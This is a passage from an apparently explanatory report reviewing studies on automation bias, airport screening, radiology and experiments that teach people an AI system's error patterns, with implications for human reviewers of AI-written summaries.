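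| Correct diagnoses before the test | No earlier failure | One earlier false diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 accepted the false diagnosis | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both combined | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Commission errors were more than three quarters less common in the group that had experienced one earlier failure. The difference is only just statistically significant. An exact test on these counts gives a p-value of 0.049, and a third error in that group would have raised it above the usual threshold of 0.05.

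Nearly all of the benefit came from the students who reached the test after five correct diagnoses. Among those who reached it after 20, the groups differed by one person. Reichenbach and colleagues found that the number of correct diagnoses before the test had no significant effect, and the counts are too small to show whether the protection fades or lasts, which affects how often training needs to be renewed.

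The click logs are more encouraging. Among the students who worked through 20 correct diagnoses over about two hours, those who experienced an early failure looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, against 92.0% for the others, and the gap did not close over time. The early-failure group's stated trust in the aid fell sharply after the failure, then climbed back slowly as the correct diagnoses accumulated. People may therefore say they trust a system again while still checking it almost completely, so a trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for a record of what they check.

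The experiment is also evidence against the strong form of the thesis, which holds that people cannot detect a type of failure they have never been shown. Of the 44 students who had only been warned, 35 rejected the first false diagnosis they met. They had an independent check and knew how to use it, and the readings were unambiguous. The results fit the weak form better, since most of the students who erred had no experience of the failure.

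### Looking without seeing

According to the logs, six of the 11 students who accepted the final false diagnosis had not looked at every reading they needed, while the other five had. An ordinary error count would not have shown this difference.

The experimenters had stopped the simulation as soon as each student made the decision and asked what the student had seen. Four of the five could not report it correctly. Three said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, as it would have been if the false diagnosis had been true, but it was actually much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could not give a clear reason for accepting its diagnosis anyway. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, just four had trouble recalling what they had checked.

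Reichenbach and colleagues call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect. The students kept checking but stopped paying attention to what the checks showed. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form of automation bias, in which people don't consult contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they knowingly override it. This effect falls between the two, because the students consulted the contrary evidence but did not knowingly override it.

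An earlier experiment with 56 students had produced similar results. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report it in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, along with a fuller account of the 88-student experiment. Fourteen students worked without an aid, and 42 used one of three versions that automated different amounts of the job. When the aid gave its first false diagnosis, 18 of the 42 accepted it, while 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified the same fault correctly. The version of the aid that students used made no significant difference.

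Of the 18 students who accepted the false diagnosis, 11 had called up every necessary reading, a much larger share than in the later experiment. Students who accepted it went through the readings at their usual pace, while those who rejected it spent longer on each reading than they had before, presumably because the reading did not fit the diagnosis.

The 56-student experiment also gives some evidence of how often people reject sound advice, which the other experiments don't report alongside how often people caught failures. When the diagnoses were correct, the students with an aid hardly ever raised a false alarm, and they sent the right repair order at the first attempt nearly 100% of the time. This suggests that the 24 who caught the false diagnosis were not just suspicious of every diagnosis.

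An organisation that supervises reviewers might require caseworkers to open the transcript and keep a log showing that they did. Such measures would not have distinguished the careful students in this experiment from most of those who went wrong. More reminders to check may not help such reviewers much either, because they already check. Experiencing failures might help if it makes people expect the readings to disagree with the aid sometimes, but the counts are too small to tell whether it reduces this kind of error.

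### Whether training can prevent automation bias

A well-known review published in the same year as the 88-student experiment seemed to rule out the whole approach. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and that simple practice cannot overcome complacency. Manzey also co-authored the Berlin experiments, so he almost certainly knew about them when writing the review.

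In several American experiments, the training consisted of an explanation. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes one in which 144 students flew a simplified flight simulator alone or in pairs. An automated monitor failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Researchers told some participants that they could verify the monitor's instructions and others that they must. They told a third group that it must verify the instructions, and also taught it about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

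Participants told only that they could verify made an average of 3.84 commission errors out of a possible six. Telling them that they must verify did not reliably reduce the number (3.31), and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each on-screen instruction. Explaining the two error types lowered the average to 2.59, about a third fewer, but had no effect on omission errors. Skitka and colleagues (2000) report the same pattern in *Automation bias and errors*, apparently from the same experiment. In *Aircrews and automation bias*, Mosier and colleagues (2001) tested display prompts and training about automation bias on professional aircrews and found that neither had an effect.

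"Prevented" in the review probably means "eliminated". In that sense the review doesn't conflict with the Berlin results, because 18.2% of the experience group overlooked each missed alarm and 4.5% of the students with an earlier false diagnosis accepted another. If the review instead means that no training reduces automation bias, both the 88-student experiment and Skitka's contradict it. In 2012, Manzey and colleagues cited the review when they suggested that training should take account of practical experience with failures.

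These experiments support the review's claim only as a warning against relying on instructions. General reminders to verify did little in any of them. A specific explanation of what goes wrong helped students with one kind of error but did not help pilots. None of the experiments compared a specific explanation with experience of the same failure, so they don't show how much of the benefit of experience a specific warning such as "the alarm sometimes fails to sound" could provide by itself.

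### From the simulator to the review queue

The direction of the Berlin findings is more reliable than the exact percentages. The share of students who accepted a first false diagnosis ranged from about 20% to 74% across the laboratory's experiments, although the simulator and the type of participant hardly changed. The students differed in how much they checked, and those in the 88-student experiment had passed a test of their skills. This variation is larger than the effect of having experienced a failure, so the drop from 20.4% to 4.5% is a poor guide to the size of the effect in other workplaces.

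All the participants were engineering students, and each encountered no more than three failures of the aid during the test session. Those who experienced failures beforehand did so on the same day as the test, often within the hour, whereas a reviewer who sees an AI failure in training may not see another for weeks. Manzey and colleagues point out that automation bias in real work develops over months and years, which a laboratory has to compress into a few hours.

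The checks were also unusually easy. Students could verify most diagnoses with two to four clicks, and the readings were always conclusive. Even so, students in the 56-person experiment skipped more steps when checks took more work. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when a check took two readings, but 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system to be sure. Verifying a summary against 50 pages of transcript takes far more effort, and the transcript may be ambiguous.

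Feedback may be the most important difference. In the spacecraft simulator, a wrong repair left the alarm light red, and an overlooked fault drove the readings further out of range until it was hard to ignore. Students learned from their mistakes because they could see them. In Skitka's flight simulator, by contrast, a gauge that entered the danger zone returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody reacted, so a participant who missed it had no way of finding out.

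In another of Skitka's experiments, with 80 students, those who had an automated monitor missed an average of 2.44 out of six events that it failed to announce, while students without a monitor missed 0.18 of the same six. The students with the monitor underestimated its reliability at announcing events, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%, but still failed to watch the gauges closely enough.

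Reviewing text is more like the flight simulator task than the spacecraft task, because no red light comes on when something is wrong. A caseworker who approves a summary with a missing fact may never hear of the mistake. Reviewers can therefore work with a failing system for months without the kind of experience that helped the Berlin students, unless someone checks their work and tells them what they missed.

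## Airport screening and radiology: finding familiar and unfamiliar targets

The Berlin experiments mainly tested whether people check an automated system. Airport screening and radiology provide better evidence on recognition, because screeners and radiologists look at every image and researchers have spent decades measuring which targets they miss.

Airport screening and radiology resemble AI review in some respects. Trained people check a long series of items, most of which have nothing wrong with them, and have to clear or flag each one. Researchers can also plant known targets among the items.

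The biggest difference from checking AI output is that a knife in a suitcase is there in the image, however hard it is to make out, whereas an invented ruling or omitted fact may leave no trace in a text. The findings therefore apply most directly to errors that are visible in the output, such as two dates that contradict each other, and less directly to errors that overseers can find only by checking a source. Screeners also decide within seconds, and those in these experiments had no machine recommendation to follow, so automation bias played no part.

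### Known and novel items in luggage

In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) tested 31 certified screeners with an average of eight years' experience. The screeners judged 128 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a gun, a knife, a home-made bomb or another prohibited item. Half of the prohibited items came from the training system at the screeners' own airport. The researchers recorded the other half, which included an Asian combat knife, for the test and checked by eye that they looked different from the training items.

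In half of the test, the screeners worked as they would at a checkpoint. In the other half, they were to clear a bag only if they recognised every object in it as harmless.

| Instruction | Known items found | Novel items found | Harmless bags flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work as usual | 79% | 58% | 9% |
| Clear only what you recognise as harmless | 90% | 71% | 25% |

When they worked as usual, the screeners missed 21% of the known items and 42% of the novel ones. These figures come from 21 of the 31 screeners. Sterchi and colleagues wanted to know what happens when people become more suspicious, so they left out ten who flagged hardly any more bags under the second instruction. Leaving them out made little difference to these figures. When working as usual, the ten missed 22% of the known items and 37% of the novel ones, and all 31 screeners together missed about 21% and 40%.

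The novel items did not escape because nobody looked at them. An eye tracker gave usable recordings for 18 of the screeners, whose eyes landed on the known item in 71% of the images that contained one and on the novel item in 74%. The loss must therefore have come later, when the screener had to recognise the object as a threat. (The recordings are not a perfect measure of looking, since the screeners found a larger share of the known items than their eyes had apparently landed on.)

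Novelty lowered the screeners' detection rate, but it stayed far above chance. They found 58% of the novel items. They would have found 9% if people flagged unfamiliar targets no more often than harmless items, as the strong form of the thesis predicts. In a second experiment, in which none of the prohibited items came from the training system, 122 screeners found 70% of them, with a false-alarm rate of 7%.

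However, the novel items were new examples of familiar kinds. A screener who has never seen an Asian combat knife has seen hundreds of other knives. The closest equivalent in AI review is showing a new fabricated citation to a reviewer who has practised on others. A failure mode that the reviewer has never met in any form is harder to recognise, and 58% is probably too optimistic for it.

The size of the gap is also uncertain because all the screeners had trained on the same items, so the novel ones may simply have been harder to see. A fairer comparison would train half of the screeners on one set of items and half on the other, then test everybody on both.

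The second instruction helped the screeners find more items of both kinds, but they would also have flagged 250 out of 1,000 harmless bags instead of 90. They took about 11 seconds on average to clear a harmless bag, up from about 7.

Sterchi and colleagues argue that the instruction only appeared to make the screeners worse at telling threats from harmless bags. Their d' for novel items fell from 1.63 to 1.27, but the formula for d' assumes that the evidence varies equally for both kinds of bag. It probably varies more for bags that contain a threat, because some threats are much easier to see than others. A measure that allows for this difference hardly changed, and Sterchi and colleagues recommend calculating both. Anyone who compares only reviewers' d' before and after training could mistake extra suspicion for a loss of skill.

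### Weekly practice and how far it transfers

At a mid-sized European airport, 209 screeners practised on a computer for about 20 minutes a week over six months. Of these, 97 used an adaptive program and 112 used a conventional course common at airports. All took the same detection test at the start, after three months and after six.

The adaptive program began by showing each threat from an easy angle. Once a screener could find it reliably, the program rotated it, then hid it behind other objects, then put it in a more cluttered bag. After every image, the program showed whether the screener's answer was right and made any threat in the bag flicker on the screen. A 20-minute session covered 150 to 300 images.

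At first, the screeners were much worse at detecting bombs than guns. After six months, those who had used the adaptive program detected bombs slightly better than guns. The conventional course had no measurable effect on any kind of item. At a second airport, with 163 screeners, the adaptive program again produced large gains, and a different conventional course produced small ones.

Hours of training are therefore a poor guide to what people have learned. The experiments do not show which feature of the adaptive program accounted for the difference, because the program also had a much larger library of threats and showed them from many more angles. The researchers also had to rely on the security companies' reports of how much the conventional groups had practised.

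Screeners probably improved so much at detecting bombs because they almost never encounter one at work. Guns have a distinctive shape, and toy guns turn up in luggage, so screeners already detected guns easily. Screeners improved least at detecting knives, which ended up as the hardest category, perhaps because knives are small and have few distinctive features.

The test also measured transfer. For every item in the adaptive program's library, it included another of similar shape that was not in the library. After three months, the screeners at the first airport had improved by 1.19 standard deviations on the items they had practised and by 0.92 on the similar ones. At the second airport, the gains were 1.77 and 1.24. The screeners' gains on the similar items were between 70% and 80% as large as their gains on the items they had practised.

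This is encouraging, but the researchers had chosen unpractised items that resembled the practised ones. They conceded that the screeners might have mistaken the unpractised items for the practised ones, without learning anything general about bombs or guns. Every bomb in the test also had a detonator, wires, explosive, a trigger and a power source, so the results do not extend to bombs that lack one of these parts.

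Other experiments found less transfer. Smith and colleagues reported in 2005 that detection dropped sharply when new images from the same categories replaced the ones people had practised on. Innovations Report's *Airport baggage screeners may need continuing education, study indicates* describes an experiment in which 16 young adults became more efficient at spotting knives in X-ray images, but the improvement did not carry over to knives of a different size. The psychologist Arthur Kramer, who led the research, concluded that the training was "relatively specific to the items on which screeners were trained".

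Transfer thus seems to depend on how closely the new target resembles the old ones. This is consistent with the narrow protection found in the Berlin experiments. A reviewer who has practised on invented court rulings may well get better at spotting invented journal articles, because the two have similar parts and need the same check.

### Targets that nobody expects

Radiologists can overlook something large when they are looking for something else. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small lumps that can be a sign of cancer. They inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of the average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty (83%) did not see it, although eye tracking showed that most of the 20 had looked straight at it.

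The gorilla has no medical significance, so missing it would not harm a patient. The review *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* points out that radiologists train to find abnormalities other than the one they are searching for, and may have specific strategies for doing so. They also know what these abnormalities look like. The 83% miss rate for the gorilla may therefore exaggerate how often radiologists would miss an unexpected but familiar disease. It is a better analogy for how often reviewers would miss an AI failure that nobody has told them to expect.

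An unfamiliar form of a known disease falls somewhere between a familiar target and an unfamiliar one. In *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) call it "nonavailability" bias when a radiologist fails to consider a rare form of breast cancer because they have never seen a similar case. Their example is imagined, and they do not measure how often the bias occurs.

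According to the review *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, radiologists who notice one abnormality in an image become less likely to notice others. Similarly, a reviewer who has just caught an invented citation may be more likely to miss an omission in the same document.

None of the untrained people who did the radiologists' task saw the gorilla either, so expertise did not cause the radiologists' blindness. But expertise can make some things harder to see. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, asked 40 fingerprint analysts and 40 novices to decide whether pairs of prints matched. For half of each group, the last pair contained a gorilla, formed by slightly thickened ridges, that covered most of one print. Nine of these 20 novices noticed it, but only two of the 20 analysts did.

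The analysts were not careless, since they spent twice as long on that pair as the novices did and were far more accurate at matching prints overall. Robson and Tangen suggest that analysts learn to ignore the thickness of the ridges, because it depends on how hard the finger pressed. The two groups did not differ reliably in noticing a small gorilla at the edge of the print, or in noticing the large one if the count includes only people who mentioned it before the researchers began asking questions.

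Learning what matters in a task also means learning what to ignore, which is one way in which practice on known failures could backfire.

### Familiar targets that are rare

People also miss familiar targets more often when those targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of items that contain a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that lowering prevalence alone can raise the share of missed targets from 10% to 30% or 40%.

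Jeremy Wolfe, the psychologist whose laboratory experiments drew attention to the effect, later helped to test it in a hospital. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a screening service. They spread these over nine months, so that only about 1% of all the mammograms showed cancer. Six of the 14 radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half showed cancer.

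The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. In the laboratory, all six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other eight. Unfamiliarity cannot explain the difference, because the images were identical.

The radiologists also flagged more healthy patients in the laboratory (27% against 20%), although that difference could be due to chance. If they had only become more willing to flag patients, d' should have stayed about the same, but it rose from about 1.4 to 1.8 on these pooled rates. Something besides prevalence may have helped, such as knowing that they were taking part in an experiment. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in other ways.

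Most of the evidence nevertheless suggests that rare targets shift people's criterion. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people needed much stronger evidence before they flagged something when targets were rare. Their sensitivity did not change reliably, and professionals were not reliably less affected than novices. The average effect may be inflated, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects.

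When targets are rare, people look at fewer of the objects in each image and clear images sooner, according to the review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. In the airport test, however, people looked at novel items as often as known ones. If an error type is both new and rare, a reviewer may therefore be less likely to read the relevant passage, because the error is rare, and less likely to recognise the error there, because it is new.

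People are more likely to miss a type of target that rarely appears, even when targets in general are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players screen luggage for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They had also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, so the figures don't separate the effect of rarity from that of unfamiliarity. In most review queues, too, the rarest faults are the least familiar. Even if 9% of summaries are faulty, a particular kind of fault might occur in one summary out of a thousand, and a caseworker could go for years without knowingly seeing it.

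Some experiments found no effect of rarity. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, even novices were no more likely to miss rare lesions than common ones. The researchers suspect their task was too easy. In another laboratory experiment, people caught many of their own misses when they had a chance to correct their last answer, which suggests that some misses come from answering too fast.

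### Feedback when most items are sound

Feedback after every decision makes the prevalence effect worse. When 98 items out of 100 are sound, almost all of the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, and people come to expect nothing. Feedback helped in the Berlin experiments, but there the aid missed two of the ten faults in training, so the students had good reason to expect more failures. Reviewers who practise on a realistic queue, with one error in a hundred outputs, might learn mainly that flagging is rarely worthwhile.

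Screeners can find more targets after a short run in which targets are frequent. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues gave newly trained screeners five sets of bags. Banned objects were rare in every set except the fourth, where they were common. The screeners found more of the objects in the fourth set, and continued to do better in the fifth, when the objects were rare again. Caruso and colleagues attribute such gains to a change in the criterion, so the screeners had probably become more willing to flag bags without getting better at recognising threats. Airports similarly project fictional threats into live X-ray images, which keeps threats from becoming too rare.

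In ordinary AI review, nobody tells reviewers whether each decision was right, so experiments with constant feedback may overstate the problem. Without feedback, people who classify items one at a time sometimes show the opposite tendency and start to include milder examples of a category as clear ones become rarer. A reviewer whose system has improved might similarly begin to flag clumsy wording as an error. If both tendencies exist, a manager can't easily tell from a change in the number of flags whether the system or the reviewer has changed.

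### Learning what harmless items look like

Trainers can show screeners most of what people normally pack, but not every possible threat. A screener who recognises phones, shoes and hairdryers can concentrate on the remaining items.

An experiment with 60 volunteers, none of them screeners, tested this idea. Each volunteer sorted X-ray images of single objects into categories, with feedback, for 196 trials. One group saw only threats, another saw only harmless items, and a third saw equal numbers of both. All three groups then judged 168 packed bags, half of which contained a threat that nobody had seen in training.

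| Training | d' | Approximate hit rate | Approximate false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats only | 1.00 | 75% | 37% |
| Harmless items only | 1.46 | 62% | 13% |
| Half and half | 1.45 | 70% | 18% |

The d' values are group averages, and the rates in the table are calculated from them and each group's average criterion. Volunteers who had studied only harmless items were better at telling dangerous bags from safe ones than those who had studied only threats, because they raised far fewer false alarms, although they missed more threats. The mixed group was about as good at telling the bags apart as the harmless-only group, and did not miss reliably more threats than the threats-only group.

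Some of the harmless items in the test had also appeared in training, which could have given those two groups an unfair advantage. But the group that had studied only harmless items was just as far ahead on bags with at most one repeated item, so repetition does not seem to explain the result. A more serious limitation is that the bags held only six objects, with little overlap. In later experiments, volunteers found fewer of the threats in bags whose contents overlapped more. A longer program combining harmless items, threats and practice on packed bags raised d' to 1.62, compared with 1.37 for the same amount of time spent only on packed bags. With 32 volunteers, that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

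The researchers had told the volunteers who studied harmless items to treat anything they did not recognise as dangerous. The certified screeners followed a similar rule when they cleared a bag only if they recognised everything in it as harmless. This made them more suspicious but no better at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones. The volunteers' gain therefore probably came from what they had learned about harmless objects rather than the rule.

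A similar exercise could be especially useful for helping caseworkers spot omissions. They might study twenty sound summaries alongside their transcripts to learn what a complete summary normally covers, such as the claimant's family, route and any arrests. In a case about political persecution, they would then notice if a summary never mentioned arrests, and would know where in the transcript to look.

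It would help less with false statements. Luggage is repetitive because thousands of travellers pack the same few models of phone and laptop, whereas the facts of asylum cases differ between claimants. A caseworker who has read hundreds of accurate summaries will still not notice a wrong date of arrest unless it conflicts with another date or they check the transcript.

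## Experiments that teach people a model's error patterns

Trainers of AI reviewers first have to find out how a system fails, whereas airport trainers already know what guns and bombs look like and so can build a library of threats. In the past five years, computer scientists have partly automated the search for failures and tested whether people who learn a model's error patterns use the model better.

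### From a list of errors to a lesson

The method has five steps:

1. Run the model on many tasks with known answers and collect its errors.
2. Group the errors that resemble one another.
3. Describe each group in words, for example "interviews in which the claimant gives dates from another calendar".
4. Teach people the descriptions and let them practise on examples with feedback.
5. Test whether they now rely on the model at the right times.

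A mistake at one step undermines the later ones. If the description doesn't capture the model's actual error pattern, people will learn the wrong lesson, however good the teaching is.

An early version had no written descriptions, so learners had to work out the patterns themselves. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) gave people recruited online a Wikipedia passage and a question about it. Participants could answer it themselves or let an AI answer, without seeing what the AI would say. The researchers sorted the questions into 11 topics, such as soccer, politics and music, and simulated an AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on the others.

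Fifty participants practised on nine examples, each from a different topic. After answering each one, they learned the correct answer and the AI's answer. They then saw two related questions and a list of words typical of the topic, and wrote down a rule for when to trust the AI. They could reread their rules during the test.

Only 25 of the 50 wrote accurate rules. Some of the others wrote rules that were too general, such as "AI is good at people" when the topic was musicians, and some wrote nothing relevant. When another 50 people learned from examples with highlighted words but no related questions, just 14 found the right rules. Working out an error pattern from a few cases is evidently hard, even when the model's errors are perfectly regular.

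The participants with accurate rules scored 62.8 out of 100 on the test, against 53.5 for the rest of their group. Part of that gap may be because careful readers do well at both tasks. The whole group of 50 scored 58.2, about the same as 50 people who had no teaching (57.6). This comparison favours the untaught group, because they could see the AI's answers during the test.

Participants also had trouble applying what they had learned. The AI was right on 7 of the 15 test questions, so someone who handed questions to it at random would get a right answer about 47% of the time. On the questions they handed over, the taught participants scored 50.7%, and even those with accurate rules scored only 53.4%.

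The experiment included a small test of transfer, since two of the 11 topics never came up in the teaching. On questions they handed to the AI, taught participants scored 51.4 for the nine practised topics and 43.0 for the other two, while the untaught group scored about the same on both sets. This pattern would be expected if the lessons did not carry over, but the difference is not statistically significant. The design also made transfer nearly impossible, because the researchers had picked the AI's bad topics at random. Its failures on soccer therefore gave no clue to its performance on politics. A real system's failures may share a cause, which would give learners something to generalise from.

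### Giving people the description

If half of the learners cannot find the pattern, trainers can tell them what it is. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) went further and displayed a written description of the pattern beside every case it applied to, so that people did not have to remember or recognise it.

In one study, 225 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, sorted satellite images, or sorted photographs of birds. A third worked alone, a third had a mock AI, and a third had the mock AI with descriptions of its accuracy on two groups of cases where it was weak. The researchers told everyone with an AI that it was 90% accurate. In fact, it was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases but only 3 of 10 cases from the weak groups, such as reviews with more than three exclamation marks.

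In the review and bird tasks, people with descriptions were more accurate than people without an AI. They did not reliably beat people who had the AI without descriptions in any task. The descriptions clearly helped with only one of the six groups on which the AI was weak, which consisted of two similar woodpeckers. On that group, people who had only the AI followed its wrong answers, while those with a description did much better.

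Describing an AI's errors to people may not help them correct those errors. For one group of hotel reviews, some participants read a description saying that the AI was right 20% of the time. They could have got 80% right by always choosing the opposite answer, but they were no more accurate on these reviews than participants without descriptions. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people knew the AI was probably wrong but did not know whether to override it.

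Participants also seemed to rely more on the AI in cases without a description. That did no harm in the experiment, because the AI was right in 95% of those cases. In a real workplace, the cases without a description include every failure that nobody has found yet, so relying more on the AI in those cases could be harmful.

### Success with traffic lights, failure with exam questions

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) automated the grouping and describing. Its program searched for groups of cases in which people tended to trust the AI too much or too little. A language model described each group, and the program looked for counterexamples to refine the description. In one illustration, the first draft described pictures of highways at night. The program found a similar picture outside the group that showed a city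 street full of cars, and the final description specified that the highway was uncongested.

Each lesson began with a case from the group. The learner made a decision, found out whether they and the AI had been right, and then read the description and saw how accurate the AI and other people were on such cases. They could browse more examples. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

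The researchers tried this on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads with the help of an image-recognition model. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions in subjects such as sociology and mathematics with the help of GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI language model.

| Who decided | Traffic lights: correct | Exam questions: correct |
|---|---|---|
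| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, no lessons, advice on screen | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points (p = 0.042 after correcting for multiple comparisons). All participants had already read a card listing the AI's accuracy on various kinds of picture, including only 62% on those with one to four traffic lights. The lessons therefore helped beyond what a fairly specific written warning did. The Berlin experiments had left open whether experience of failures would provide this extra benefit.

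It is less clear which part of the lessons helped. Another group practised with feedback but without descriptions, on cases that a different program had selected, and reached 80.4%. This was not reliably better than no lessons or reliably worse than the full lessons.

On the exam questions, the lessons made no difference. Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that people were much worse at the questions than the AI, so they could gain little by ignoring it. The second is that GPT-3.5-turbo added a one-sentence explanation to each answer, often with signs of uncertainty, so even people without lessons could tell when to be careful.

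### Coverage and error ratio

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the method had failed on exam questions. They first asked whether language models have error patterns worth teaching, since nobody can memorise errors that are scattered over hundreds of small types.

They judge a pattern by two numbers:

coverage = wrong answers within the pattern ÷ all the model's wrong answers

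error ratio = wrong answers within the pattern ÷ right answers within the pattern

Suppose a system writes 500 summaries, of which 100 are faulty and 400 sound. An analyst finds three candidate patterns, which may overlap. (The numbers are invented.)

| Pattern | Faulty | Sound | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates from another calendar | 30 | 30 | 30% | 1.0 |
| Transcript longer than 30 pages | 80 | 220 | 80% | 0.36 |
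| Claimant has a twin | 2 | 1 | 2% | 2.0 |

The calendar pattern is worth teaching because it accounts for many of the errors, and half of the summaries that fit it are faulty. Most of the errors occur in summaries of long transcripts, but nearly three quarters of those summaries are sound, so a warning about them would cause many needless checks. The twin pattern is a reliable sign of an error, but a reviewer may never encounter it.

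In signal detection terms, a reviewer who flags every summary with unfamiliar dates, and no others, has a hit rate of 30%, equal to the pattern's coverage. Their false-alarm rate is 7.5% (30 out of 400), so their d' is about 0.9. Coverage is therefore the largest share of errors a reviewer can catch by knowing only the pattern.

There is no correct threshold for the error ratio. Stringham and colleagues used 0.5, meaning the model gets at least one in three such questions wrong, but suggested that a lower ratio could justify a warning in medicine. They applied the threshold to 4,900 school mathematics problems already labelled using 49 curriculum standards, such as solving linear equations.

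GPT-3.5-turbo had five standards above the threshold, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had one, which covered 11.2% of its errors. On the exam questions, two health subjects and every mathematics subject were above the threshold for GPT-3.5-turbo. Patterns worth teaching existed, so a lack of them cannot explain why the earlier lessons failed.

A GPT-4o user has only one pattern to learn, but nearly nine tenths of the errors fall outside it. Because the two models' error patterns differ, two research teams could test the same lessons on the same problems and reach opposite conclusions if they chose different models. The researchers also left out a standard with an accuracy of zero because its extreme error ratio would have skewed the analysis, but a trainer would teach that type of problem first, since the model always gets it wrong.

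Both models are long out of date, and newer models may not have the same weak spots. Some evidence suggests that broader types of failure last longer. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, sorted failures from 100,000 chatbot conversations into eight types. When they replaced the original replies with those of three newer models, failures became much rarer, but the mix of types seemed stable.

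### How well programs describe the patterns

Stringham and colleagues next tested whether automatic methods could find the patterns the team already knew about. A language model scored each description from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match), and a person who checked some of the scores largely agreed with them.

The simplest method was to give GPT-4o all the questions a model had got wrong and ask what they had in common. A description that scores 4 is usually good enough to teach, while one that scores 3 often leaves out something important. This method's average scores ranged from 2.9 to 4.5, depending on the model and the set of questions. The program from the 2023 experiment never scored above 3.25.

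Poor descriptions can mislead people. One known error pattern was multiplying and dividing with fractions. A description that scored 2 described it as "complex fraction arithmetic, especially addition and subtraction", which would teach people to distrust the model on the wrong operations.

Having fewer patterns to find did not make the job easier. The simplest method scored 3.0 on GPT-4o, which had one pattern, and about 3.7 on GPT-3.5-turbo, which had five. Giving the program the model's written reasoning sometimes helped, but sometimes it made the descriptions vaguer, with more remarks about the problems' complexity.

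### Learning to predict failures

Flawed descriptions might explain why the 2023 lessons did not help with exam questions, but Stringham and colleagues taught the same descriptions to 20 new people and got a positive result, because they measured something else. They asked participants whether they would use the AI for each exam question, would not use it, or were uncertain, rather than asking for an answer. Participants did this for 20 questions before the lessons and for the same 20, in a different order, afterwards.

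Eighteen of the 20 participants improved. Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size (unrelated to d'), was 0.88, which researchers conventionally call large. The p-value of 0.0009 implies that this d is the average improvement divided by the standard deviation of the individual improvements, so it shows that people improved fairly consistently, but not by how many percentage points. Participants with a graduate-level background in computer science gained 11 points on average, and the others gained 20. The weakest participant was still right only 25% of the time after the lessons.

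The 18 improvements out of 20 are unlikely to be due to chance, but they may not be due to what the lesson taught. The experiment had no control group, so it cannot show how much people would have improved by answering again without the lesson. The questions were repeated, and having already thought about each one may have helped. Participants also knew the lesson was about when to trust the AI, and may have looked for chances to apply it.

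The participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends. The researchers first tried to recruit strangers online, but in a pilot they trusted only two of six to have understood the task. People who know the researchers may try harder than staff on a compulsory course. But the students probably already knew a lot about language models, and so had less to learn.

The test's design may also have inflated the gain. Five questions in each round fitted none of the descriptions, and the right response was to recognise this. Participants scored 0% on these questions before the lessons and 63% afterwards, but they had little reason to give that response before they had read any descriptions. If these questions made up a quarter of the overall score, they contributed about 16 points to the average gain.

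### Applying a pattern where it does not belong

The results by subject are more informative than the average. Predictions improved for most subjects, stayed the same for computer science and got worse for four others.

| Subject | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
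| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The descriptions name nearly all the subjects that improved. They name none of the four that got worse, but people could easily connect those four with a description of something else. For example, one description said that the model did well on questions related to sociology, and participants seem to have counted moral scenarios as sociology. The model was weak on moral scenarios, but participants predicted failure on only three of these questions after the lessons, down from 16 before.

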